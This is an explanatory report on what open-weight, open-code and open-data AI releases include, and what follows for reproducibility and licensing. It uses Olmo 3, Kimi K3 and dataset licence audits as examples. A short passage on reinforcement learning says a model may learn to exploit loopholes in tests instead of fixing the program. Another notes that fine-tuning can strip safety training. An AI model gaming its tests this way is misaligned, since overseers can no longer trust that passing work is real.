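# Open weights, open code and open data in AI: what each requires and what follows for reproducibility and legal risk

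## The parts of an AI model and the rights attached to them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers computed from examples, rather than on rules written by a programmer. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. A developer can publish the weights, the code that produced them, the code that runs them, the data they were computed from, or any combination of these, and each part can carry its own licence.

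Developers have called nearly all of these mixtures "open", so the terms need defining. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whatever else the developer withholds. Open code is source code under an open-source licence; it may be the code that trains the model, the code that runs it, or both. Open data is training data that anyone may obtain, use, change and share. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, all under open terms. Most publicly downloadable models are only open-weight, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

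### A model with one weight

Suppose someone has three measurements, each a pair (x, y): (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9) and (3, 6.2). Since y looks roughly twice as large as x, they use the model y = wx, which has a single weight, w. The least-squares value of w minimizes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − wx)². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σxy / Σx². Here Σxy = 2.1 + 7.8 + 18.6 = 28.5 and Σx² = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so w = 28.5/14 ≈ 2.036.

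The three pairs are the training data. The formula for w is the training code, 2.036 is the weights file, and the instruction "multiply x by w" is the inference code, which runs a finished model.

Someone who has only the weight, 2.036, can make predictions. For x = 4, the model gives 8.14. They can also adjust the weight to fit new evidence. If a new measurement is (4, 8.4), the error is 0.257, and a small correction in proportion to it gives 2.036 + 0.01 × 4 × 0.257 = 2.046. Developers adjust large models in much the same way, which is called fine-tuning.

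Someone who also has the data and the training code can do more. If the third measurement is faulty, they can drop it and refit, which gives 9.9/5 = 1.98. They can also change the form of the model by adding a constant, and refitting it to the three original points gives y = 2.05x − 0.03. Nobody can derive either result from 2.036 alone. Even knowing which point was faulty would not help, because removing it requires the two sums, 28.5 and 14, and the weight preserves only their ratio.

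### From raw data to outputs

Large models have billions of weights, and no formula can calculate them in one step. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example to follow from start to finish because its developers published every stage of the work. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call the whole sequence of data, code and intermediate models the "model flow".

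The team started with raw text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, stray symbols, repetition and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion, and trimming repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Adding academic papers, program code and mathematics produced a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

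To decide how much of each source in the pool to use, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million weights on different blends and compared their scores. The final mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages shrank from 8.1 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.5 trillion in the mix, while program code grew from 137 billion to 409 billion because the mix repeats it about three times. Two developers can therefore both start from Common Crawl and train on very different text. Ettinger and colleagues released the pool, the mix and the processing code that turned one into the other.

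Training code then produces the weights. It needs an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation ("multiply by w" in the example above), and settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each correction. The weights start as random numbers. The code reads a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. At intervals it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

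A checkpoint that holds only the weights is enough to run a half-trained model, but not to continue training exactly as before. The optimiser, the code that computes corrections to the weights, usually keeps running averages of past corrections for every weight. A run that restarts without this optimiser state will drift from its original path. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) released 386 full training states for a suite of experimental language models. Each holds the weights, the optimiser state and the position reached in the data, so others can resume the run as well as test the model. Their code also regenerates the order of the documents from a seed (a starting number for a repeatable shuffle), so anyone can trace which documents went into a checkpoint.

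The first long training run produces a base model, which can do little more than continue a piece of text. Olmo's developers trained theirs further on worked examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. This produced separate models for step-by-step reasoning and ordinary chat, each with its own datasets and final weights. A chat model's training data therefore consists of several collections, and a developer may release some and withhold others. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

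Inference code loads the weights, converts a user's prompt into tokens, runs the model on them and turns the result back into text. The files usually come with documentation: a technical report, a model card (a short account of what the model is for and how it scored in tests) and sometimes a data card describing the training set.

### What a licence can grant

A licence is permission from the owner of a right in a work to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, often on conditions. A model licence's legal effect therefore depends on which rights exist in each part of the model and who owns them.

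Copyright covers original expression by human authors, such as articles, recordings and program code, and it arises without registration. A file posted online without a licence is therefore not free to reuse. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence.

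The European Union adds a database right, which EUR-Lex, its official law site, describes as similar to copyright but distinct from it. The right covers databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if the work involved no creativity. Patents protect inventions, and an inventor has to apply for them. Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it confidential. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* suggests trade secret protection for AI where outsiders see only a system's output. A developer who publishes the weights loses this protection for them, but may keep it for training data and code that stay in-house.

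Code raises few difficulties because people write it and copyright covers it. The status of weights is much less clear. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright probably does not cover them. An automatic process sets the individual numbers, while the US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised creative control. The numbers are also functional, and copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation.

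US courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects model weights. Copying a compiled program is infringement, even though the program is also an unreadable string of ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley argue persuasively that weights are different because nobody wrote them, whereas a compiler translates something a person wrote. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, describes bare weights as unlikely to be patentable, and the United States has no database right that could protect them instead.

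The law is less clear in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a post on the publisher's copyright blog, argues that a weights file is a database because it is a collection of separate, retrievable values. But when deciding whether a database is protected, the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material and ignores money spent on creating it. The post answers that training organises information already present in the data. That seems strained, at least for the one-weight model, where 2.036 is not among the measurements and is created by the fit. Drazdauskas (2025), in *Artificial neural network as an object of legal relationships*, does conclude that weights can qualify in some jurisdictions. Where the EU database right applies, it lasts 15 years and belongs only to makers based in the EU.

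Whether copyright exists affects how a licence can be enforced. A person who copies a copyrighted work in breach of a licence condition infringes the copyright, and a US appeals court held in 2008 that open-source licences can set such conditions. Without copyright, the terms can at most be a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.

A licence also cannot grant rights that the licensor does not hold. Permissive terms on a set of weights do not clear the rights of the people whose writing or recordings went into the training data, and Chae and colleagues point out that those people may still bring claims.

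### Licence families

A permissive licence allows any use and requires little more than keeping the notices. MIT and Apache 2.0 are the usual ones, and Apache 2.0 also grants a licence to contributors' patents. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also allows any use, but people who pass the work on may not add restrictions that deny others the same freedoms. A use-restricted licence lets people download and change a model but bars certain uses or users. One of the Open and Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL), for example, forbids using the model to give medical advice.

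Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, and 17.8% had custom licences that restricted use.

Data and documents have their own licences. CC BY, from the non-profit Creative Commons, allows any use that credits the author. CC0 is a legal tool that owners use to give up their rights as far as the law allows. A work in the public domain, by contrast, has no copyright to give up, for instance because it has expired. Copyright lasts longer in some countries than in others, so a book can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another.

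A single release often combines several licences. Oba and colleagues put their weights and their own code under Apache 2.0 and their data order under ODC-By, an attribution licence for databases, while some code they borrowed stays under BSD-3, another permissive licence. White and colleagues recommend matching the licence to the kind of artefact, and they class weights as data. The table lists the licences they prefer or accept. "OSI-approved" means approved by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the list of open-source licences, and CDLA-Permissive is a permissive licence written for data.

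| Artefact | Kind | Rights that may be involved | Licences in White and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | Data | Copyright of the original authors; EU database right | CC BY or CDLA-Permissive preferred, any accepted |
| Processing, training and inference code | Code | Copyright; sometimes patents | Any OSI-approved licence |
| Checkpoints and optimiser state | Data | As for final weights | Open data licence such as CDLA-Permissive |
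| Final weights | Data | Copyright doubtful; perhaps EU database right; trade secret until release | CDLA-Permissive preferred, OSI-approved accepted |
| Reports, model cards, data cards | Documentation | Copyright | CC BY preferred |

### The four freedoms and the preferred form

The idea that a licence should guarantee certain freedoms comes from software. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. People now usually shorten these to use, study, modify and share. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary file, which a machine can run but people can hardly read. Permission alone therefore does not secure these freedoms, since a user with only the binary can do little with the legal right to modify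 a program.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) grew out of the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. It forbids licences to discriminate against persons or fields of endeavour, which excludes use-restricted licences. It also requires developers to supply their source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately obscured code does not qualify, nor do intermediate files generated by a tool. The Free Software Foundation similarly describes source code as whatever form a developer actually changes.

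That is easy to identify for an ordinary program. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says nobody had a clear answer for AI when the organisation began work on its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which it published in October 2024.

A 2025 proposal within Debian treats training data and training software as a model's source and the weights as its binary, because training software turns data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. On this view, fine-tuning allows only narrow modifications. It does not let a user improve the architecture or replace the tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) to support a new language, just as nobody could add a constant to the model y = wx if they had only the weight, 2.036. The OSI disagrees that training data is source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily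 go back to the data.

A compiled program has one preferred form for modification, and its author can point to the files. For a trained model, it is unclear whether the preferred form is the weights, the data and code that produced them, or all of these together. Developers' practice supports both the weights and the data and code as answers. The Olmo team made its reasoning and chat models from the weights of its own base model, but it made the base model by building new datasets and training from scratch. *What is source code?*, an essay on free software, proposes that the preference that counts is that of whoever last modified the work. By that test, the answer could change from one version of a model to the next.

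## What releasing weights allows, and what releasing code adds

An open-weight release is usually a folder of files on Hugging Face. *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* (Liu) lists the contents of one such folder from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. The folder has 62 files of weights and a much smaller set of text files. Most language models come in a similar folder.

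### The files in a release

The weight files take up nearly all the space. In a user's copy of a later Kimi release on Hugging Face, most of the 64 weight files are about 9.8 GB each, while the configuration file is 5.4 kB. The weight files use safetensors, a format that stores arrays of numbers and cannot carry executable code.

The small configuration file describes the model's architecture: the number of layers, their width and the type of each. Inference code reads it to set up the calculation before loading the weights. Researchers also use it. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examines Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Based on the configuration file, the paper reports that 24 of K3's 93 layers can access every earlier token, while the other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size. It gives no such figures for a 2.4-trillion-weight model previewed the same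 month, because the developer had not disclosed that model's layout.

The tokeniser's vocabulary and rules are in separate files. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries, and each has its own row of weights, so the model is useless with any other tokeniser. A chat template arranges a conversation into the single stream of tokens that the model takes as input, with markers to show who wrote each message. A few more lines set defaults, such as how random the choice of each token is.

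In its instructions for K3, Moonshot AI tells users to turn on trust_remote_code, an option that makes the loading program fetch and run Moonshot's own inference code, written in Python. The same page has commands for vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that run models from many developers. Someone who uses either program may need little or none of Moonshot's code.

The README file doubles as the model card. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size (2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion used for each token), its scores on more than 40 tests and advice on using it. Some of this advice can't be guessed from the weights. Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that keep the model's earlier reasoning, so a program using K3 has to send that reasoning back with each new message. If it sends only the visible answers, the input doesn't resemble the training examples.

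### What a reuser can do with the weights

Anyone with these files and enough hardware can run the model without involving the developer. They can keep confidential text on their own machines, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or make users install an update.

Hardware is the main limit. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that K3's weights come to 1.56 TB, so it would take twenty 80 GB graphics chips just to hold them. Each token uses only a fraction of the weights, but they normally all need to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. Other models are far smaller. ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can run on a single 80 GB chip, and gpt-oss-20b on a device with 16 GB of memory.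 *Position*, by Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), describes weights alone as "inert" for all but a small elite with the money and engineers to deploy them. That is fair for K3, but gpt-oss-20b can run in 16 GB, an ordinary amount of memory for a laptop.

Quantising a model means storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller. Rounding the single weight in the earlier example from 2.036 to 2.0 changes the prediction for x = 4 from 8.14 to 8. In a large model many such errors partly cancel, so a reuser can often round 16-bit weights to eight or even four bits with little loss of quality. Moonshot itself quantised K3 to a four-bit format, and simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so that the weights would adapt to it. The file size is consistent with this, since 1.56 TB spread over 2.8 trillion weights is about 4.5 bits each, which leaves a little room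 for scaling factors and for parts with higher precision. At 16 bits per weight the model would take up 5.6 TB.

Fine-tuning needs training code, but it doesn't have to be the original developer's, because standard libraries can fine-tune any model whose architecture they support. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes.

Releasing weights alone allows more than "superficial fine-tuning", which is the limit the Open Source Initiative describes in its page on open weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, as K3 with much more training on top. The score Moonshot reports on a test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software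 flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%. Another company could start from K3's weights and attempt something similar, although it would need its own tasks, its own training system and many chips.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change.

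Merging combines two or more sets of weights, most simply by averaging them. Suppose one person fine-tunes the weight 2.036 to 2.046 and another, with different data, fine-tunes it to 2.020. The average is 2.033, and its predictions fall halfway between theirs. In a model with billions of weights and a non-linear calculation, averaging doesn't guarantee a useful result. But it often works when both versions were fine-tuned from the same base model, and it needs no training data and very little computing.

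Weights also let researchers study and modify a model's internals, which an online service that returns only text does not allow. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) examines the channels that hold a running summary of the text in Kimi Linear, a smaller Moonshot model. It calculates from the weights that only about 0.6% of these channels in the base model retain information for more than 8,000 tokens. When the researchers capped retention at 16,384 tokens without retraining, the model's error on the last 2,000 tokens of the test texts hardly changed.

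### What a reuser cannot do with the weights alone

In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Marcus gives examples of work that needs more than weights. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit posts cannot remove them and retrain it. Someone building a legal model cannot filter out common law to stop the model confusing it with statute. A regulator cannot measure bias in the training data, and a scientist cannot check whether the data included the answers to a benchmark.

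No one can remove the Reddit posts, just as no one could drop the faulty measurement from the one-weight model, because nothing in the weights shows how much each example contributed. Further training can stop a model from producing something, but the original examples will still have shaped the rest of its behaviour.

Marcus is a little too absolute about the benchmark. A model that can complete a long, distinctive question word for word was almost certainly trained on it, but a model that can't may still have been.

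The same difficulty affects claims about filtering. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before it released the weights, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. According to Constantin, the company says an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks in the software-flaws test, against 81% for the released model. Outsiders can download the released model and test it on similar tasks, but without the unfiltered version or either dataset, they cannot see what Moonshot removed or confirm that the removal caused the gap. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so unless Moonshot retrained K3 from scratch, the filtering could not have affected what K3 had already learned.

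Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, so what Moonshot filtered out matters to anyone who relies on that filtering for safety. A reuser could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking material and measure how quickly its score rises. That would test how robust the model is, but would not reveal what had been filtered out.

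A reuser also cannot trace a behaviour to its cause in training. Moonshot says that the share of false claims in its own stress test fell from 23.4% with K3 to 8.3% with K3.1 Pro. A researcher with both sets of weights could compare the models and perhaps find the layers involved, but not the examples or rewards that caused the change. Tan and colleagues say that outsiders without the training data can only observe outputs. The work on Kimi Linear shows that they can do more than that, but the main point holds, because explaining how a model works does not explain how it came to work that way.

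Releasing more of the pipeline makes it possible to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 with the means to do this. Checkpoints also help, because if a behaviour appears between two of them, a researcher can start with the text that the model processed in between. Prelude 9B, which the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released in December 2026, comes with earlier checkpoints. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), a lab can pick a checkpoint and look up what was happening in the training run at that point.

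### Inference code and training code

Developers who call a model's code open often mean only the inference code. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama models as an example. An older example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model from 2022. OpenAI released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with code that loads a recording, runs the model and writes out a transcript. It did not release the training code or the 680,000 hours of transcribed audio in the training set. Other people have fine-tuned Whisper with training code from other libraries, but they cannot rerun the original training.

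Programmers can often rewrite missing inference code because the configuration and the labels in the weight files reveal much of the calculation, and a technical report usually fills in the rest. If a working copy of the model exists, they can check their version by giving both the same input and comparing the outputs. Training code is much harder to recover because the weights record only the end result of training, and many different training procedures could have produced them.

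According to the Open Source Initiative's page on open weights, complete training code includes the scripts that create and curate the dataset. Olmo 3's filters are an example. The code also includes the training loop, with its hyperparameters and schedules. A schedule sets how something changes during training, such as the size of each correction or the length of the texts. Diogenes, in a third-party inventory also titled *Kimi K3*, describes a four-stage schedule in which Moonshot lengthened K3's training texts from 8,000 tokens to a million.

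According to Diogenes's summary of Moonshot's technical report, the later stages of K3's training began with worked examples. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to produce nine expert models, which differed in subject area and reasoning effort, and finally trained one model to imitate them. Only the final model's weights were released, so reusers do not get the nine expert models.

Reinforcement learning also needs environments. One for programming might contain a broken program, an isolated computer (a sandbox) where the model can edit and run it, and a set of tests. The model attempts the task many times, the tests score each attempt, and the optimiser makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in the higher-scoring attempts. If the tests have a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of fixing the program. Anyone trying to explain such behaviour would want to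 see the tests.

Some tasks, such as giving advice, have no automatic check. A developer can score the answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The developer can also give a general-purpose model a grading prompt, a written set of instructions for scoring answers. If the prompt says to give thorough answers higher scores, the finished model may become long-winded. A complete release would therefore include the grading prompts and the reward models' weights as well as the program that uses them.

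Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning on hundreds of domains together. In its blog post, the company mentions the training framework, the sandboxes, the scheduling of attempts and a shared platform for checking the quality of environments. The basic training loop is a small part of such a system.

The last component is evaluation code, which matters because a score depends on how the developer ran the test. K3 scored 43.5% on HLE-Full, a difficult exam, without tools and 56.0% with them. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 90.4% with its full context and 91.2% when the software condensed the conversation at 300,000 tokens. Moonshot explains these settings in footnotes to its model card, but working code would also show details that footnotes leave out, such as the exact wording of the prompts.

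### Why training code counts when compilers do not

The Open Source Initiative concludes that without training code, others cannot build their own versions of a model. The Open Source Definition does not require developers to supply a compiler with their source code, and the Debian proposal compares training software to a compiler, which might suggest that training code is exempt too. The Initiative answers that training code is not standardised, whereas compilers are, either formally, as with the C language, or in practice, as with Python. People accepted that programmers could develop open-source software with proprietary tools because those tools were standardised.

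The C standard defines what a program should do, so two correct compilers can produce different binaries that behave the same way. But no standard defines which weights training on a dataset should produce. For the one-weight model, three reasonable methods give different weights from the same three measurements: least squares gives 2.036, minimising the sum of the absolute errors gives 2.067, and averaging the ratios y/x gives 2.039.

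Someone with the three measurements and the number 2.036 could find the method used by trying each one. But training a large model involves hundreds of such choices, and one attempt to reproduce it can cost as much as the original training run. So the Open Source Initiative is right that missing training code is a different problem from a missing compiler.

The lack of a standard is a less convincing reason to publish the parts of training code that are already standard. Tan and colleagues mention PyTorch and Megatron-LM, two open-source libraries that many developers share. If everyone used the same training loop, this reason for publishing it would no longer apply. Developers would still have a reason to publish the filters, schedules and grading prompts, because these record decisions about one particular model.

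Software licences already make this distinction. Version 3 of the GPL treats the scripts that control compilation as part of a program's source, but exempts general-purpose tools used unmodified. Much of a model's training code resembles those scripts. That resemblance seems a better justification for the rule, and it would still hold if the industry settled on one training library.

A harder objection is that training data is not standardised either, yet the Open Source Initiative lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share. The Initiative defends this partly on legal grounds. It also reports that the volunteers who analysed AI systems for its definition of open source AI considered training and data-processing code more important than access to the data for modifying a system.

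That is plausible for people who have their own data. A hospital could follow a published description of a dataset, assemble its own patient records in the same structure and run the published training code on them. With only the weights, it could fine-tune the old model but not train a new one by the same method. The code is not enough, however, for the developer who wants to remove Reddit posts.

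### Releases from 2025 and 2026

The table compares several recent releases, with Whisper as an older reference point. Mooncake is Moonshot's system for serving language models efficiently.

| Release | Weights | Code | Withheld or still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (2022) | Yes | Inference | Training code and data |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Yes | Inference | Training code and data |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Yes | Inference; parts of the training system | Training datasets |
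| Prelude 9B (2026) | Yes, with checkpoints | Code, configuration, logs and evaluations | Data from the last training phase |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Yes, with checkpoints | Data processing, training and evaluation | None of the main parts |
| Mooncake (2025) | None | Serving system | Not applicable |

K3 is the hardest of these to classify. Diogenes counts six engineering repositories under MIT or Apache 2.0, while the weights have their own, more restrictive licence. The repositories include fast routines for the attention calculation, a library that coordinates the chips holding different parts of the model, and the sandbox platform used in reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* calls them parts of the company's infrastructure. They are useful open training code because another lab could use them to train a model, but they are general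 tools rather than the scripts for training a particular model.

Moonshot released its method for collecting the training datasets but not the datasets, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes that nobody could reproduce the pipeline from scratch. The K3 licence covers "inference and training code", which lets people use whatever code Moonshot supplies under the licence but does not guarantee that this includes the complete training code.

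Prelude 9B goes further because its configuration and logs document a particular training run. OpenEuroLLM released the code, configuration, logs and evaluations under Apache 2.0, but was still preparing the data from the last phase when it announced the model on 2 December. Olmo 3 includes the whole sequence, as does Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page lists training data, code, weights and methods as open.

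Such complete releases are exceptions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. People also disagree about which releases are complete. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron models as truly open source, along with Olmo, but Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) points out that Nvidia has released a good amount of its data, but not all of it.

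Code without weights is useful mainly to people who build or run models themselves. Moonshot AI published the code and data for Mooncake, a system for serving models, alongside a research paper, and a company could use the system to serve some other model. Code for a specific model can also be useful without its weights. A script on Hugging Face's *kimi k3* page uses K3's configuration to make a miniature version with random weights. The miniature produces gibberish because it is untrained, but engineers can use it to check that their software can load and run the architecture.

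## Open data: from full release to a written description

Moonshot described how it collected K3's training data but released none of it. A developer can instead publish the dataset, publish a list of links to its contents, name a source that sells it or grants access on request, or disclose nothing.

The Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows a developer to share, and it asks developers for something different in each case.

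| Class of data | What the developer must publish | How a reuser gets the data | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The dataset | Downloads it | A rights holder forces its removal |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | A list of the data and where to find it | Collects it from the original sites | Pages change, vanish or block crawlers |
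| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | The name of the data and where to get it | Buys or requests it | The supplier refuses, or asks too much |
| Unshareable: privacy or other law prevents sharing | A detailed description | Gathers similar data | Nobody can check the description |

Most developers disclose very little about their training data. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust the Label* that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have a training dataset named in their metadata.

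The final text of the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* also requires a "complete description of all data used for training", whatever its class, including where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The release candidate required only a "detailed" description. The definition's data clause requires this description and lists of sources, but not the data itself. The rule that developers must share open data comes from the Initiative's answers to frequently asked questions, so a developer could perhaps satisfy the letter of the definition without sharing that data.

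The same text can also fall into different classes for different people. The Initiative says a developer may be confident that local law allows them to use a text but unable to promise the same to someone in another country. *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a post on the Initiative's forum, gives the example of a web page that anyone can read, whose owner has reserved all rights but has not opted out of AI training. The post treats training on the page as lawful and republishing it as unlawful. The developer can still publish which version of the page they used, when and how they retrieved it, and how they split it into tokens. According to the post, a draft of the definition accepted this information only if a skilled person could use it to build an equivalent system.

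### How disclosure fails

Even a fully released dataset may not stay available. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) mentions copyright takedowns of the Pile, a popular training set drawn from 22 sources, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) records that the Pile went offline. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it, but others could no longer get it from its publisher.

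Other datasets shrink gradually. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), users of The Stack v2, a large collection of code, must comply with updates that remove files at their authors' request. Two people who download the dataset a year apart may therefore train on different data.

Lists of links decay even if nobody objects to them. If 5% of the pages on a list disappeared each year, about 77% would remain after five years, and the text of some of those would have changed. A checksum, a short code computed from a page's contents, would reveal the change but not restore the original. Other pages stay online for readers but block crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. Kandpal and colleagues cite a sharp rise in such blocking in mid-2023. The Open Source Initiative accepts that public data degrades in this way and wants a description of the data partly as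 a fallback.

Dataset names can be as unreliable as links. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,514 different dataset names from model cards on Hugging Face. It matched 10,193 of them to actual datasets but could not find the other 2,321.

Soofi S, a German and English model, was trained almost entirely on public datasets, many of them Nvidia's, but 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase came from Genios, a commercially licensed corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises token counts and repetition rates for every source, but only aggregate statistics about the text of Genios. It says that Soofi S satisfies the OSAID but falls short of a stricter open-data standard in this one component. That seems right, since the OSAID accepts data that others can buy. But a supplier may charge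 a competitor more than a university, or refuse to license the text for training at all.

A written description gives a reuser the least information. Suppose the developer of the one-weight model had withheld the three measurements and written only that x was 1, 2 and 3 and that the readings of y were accurate to about 0.2. A reuser following this description might measure (1, 1.9), (2, 4.1) and (3, 5.9), which gives w = 27.8/14 ≈ 1.986. That is close to the developer's 2.036 and, for most purposes, substantially equivalent. But the reuser could not tell from it whether the original third measurement was faulty, or whether the developer had described the data honestly.

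For some data, a description is the most anyone can offer. Privacy law may let a hospital train a model on its patients' records but not publish them, and removing the names doesn't always hide who the patients are. This is why the Open Source Initiative accepts a description that other hospitals can follow with their own records.

The Initiative's other example is Indigenous knowledge, much of which is protected in ways that do not fit later systems of exclusive rights and sharing. Unlike copyright, which eventually expires and usually has an identifiable owner, a community's rules about who may hear a story may have no expiry date, and there may be no single person with the authority to sign a licence. A story can therefore be in the public domain under copyright law even though the people who keep it do not want it published.

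### Two layers of rights

When a developer publishes a dataset, an open licence from its compilers covers only the rights in the compilation, meaning the selection and arrangement of the items and whatever the compilers added. The licence does not cover the separate rights in each item, which usually belong to whoever wrote or recorded it.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to show how such datasets are made. Its creators took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. They could choose the terms for the questions, but the paragraphs remained under Wikipedia's share-alike licence, which requires adaptations to carry the same licence. Large web collections such as Dolma and FineWeb use ODC-By, a licence that covers the database but not the documents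 in it. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the people who wrote those documents keep their copyright.

A dataset's annotations can be openly licensed even when many of the underlying articles are not. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) examines a medical dataset whose prompts and annotations are under the MIT licence. Of the 2,657 articles used for training, 1,226 (46%) have restrictive terms or no stated licence. The author fine-tuned a private model on all the articles and a model for release on only the permissively licensed ones. The separation is incomplete because the method for selecting passages still uses word counts from all 2,657 articles.

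The developers of Enemray, a model for the Hassaniya dialect of Arabic, decided not to release its weights. The base model is under Apache 2.0, but *Enemray* (2026) explains that some of the fine-tuning datasets bar commercial use and others state no licence. The law may not require this much caution. Mahari and colleagues note that it is an open question whether a trained model counts as a derivative of its training data, and the medical author also found this unsettled.

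Books3 is an extreme example of a dataset whose licence did not cover the works in it. According to Jewitt and colleagues in *Don't Trust the Label*, it contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT licence label, although the rights holders had given no permission. The Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023.

### Audits of licence labels

Mahari and colleagues carried out the first large audit of such labels in 2023, as part of a volunteer project called the Data Provenance Initiative. They traced each of the 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections back to the licence its creators had chosen. Legal experts helped sort the licences by whether they allowed commercial use. The team then compared the results with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a research index.

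| Site | No licence label | Label in the right category | Label too permissive | Unsupported commercial label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 9% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 2% |

Tracing the licences reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to 31%. The "too permissive" column also includes restricted datasets that had no label. The last column, calculated from the audit's counts, includes only datasets labelled for commercial use when their creators had not allowed it. Mahari and colleagues think many contributors mistook a licence for the code in a repository for a licence for the data. They also classed OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, so some of the errors depend on that debatable choice.

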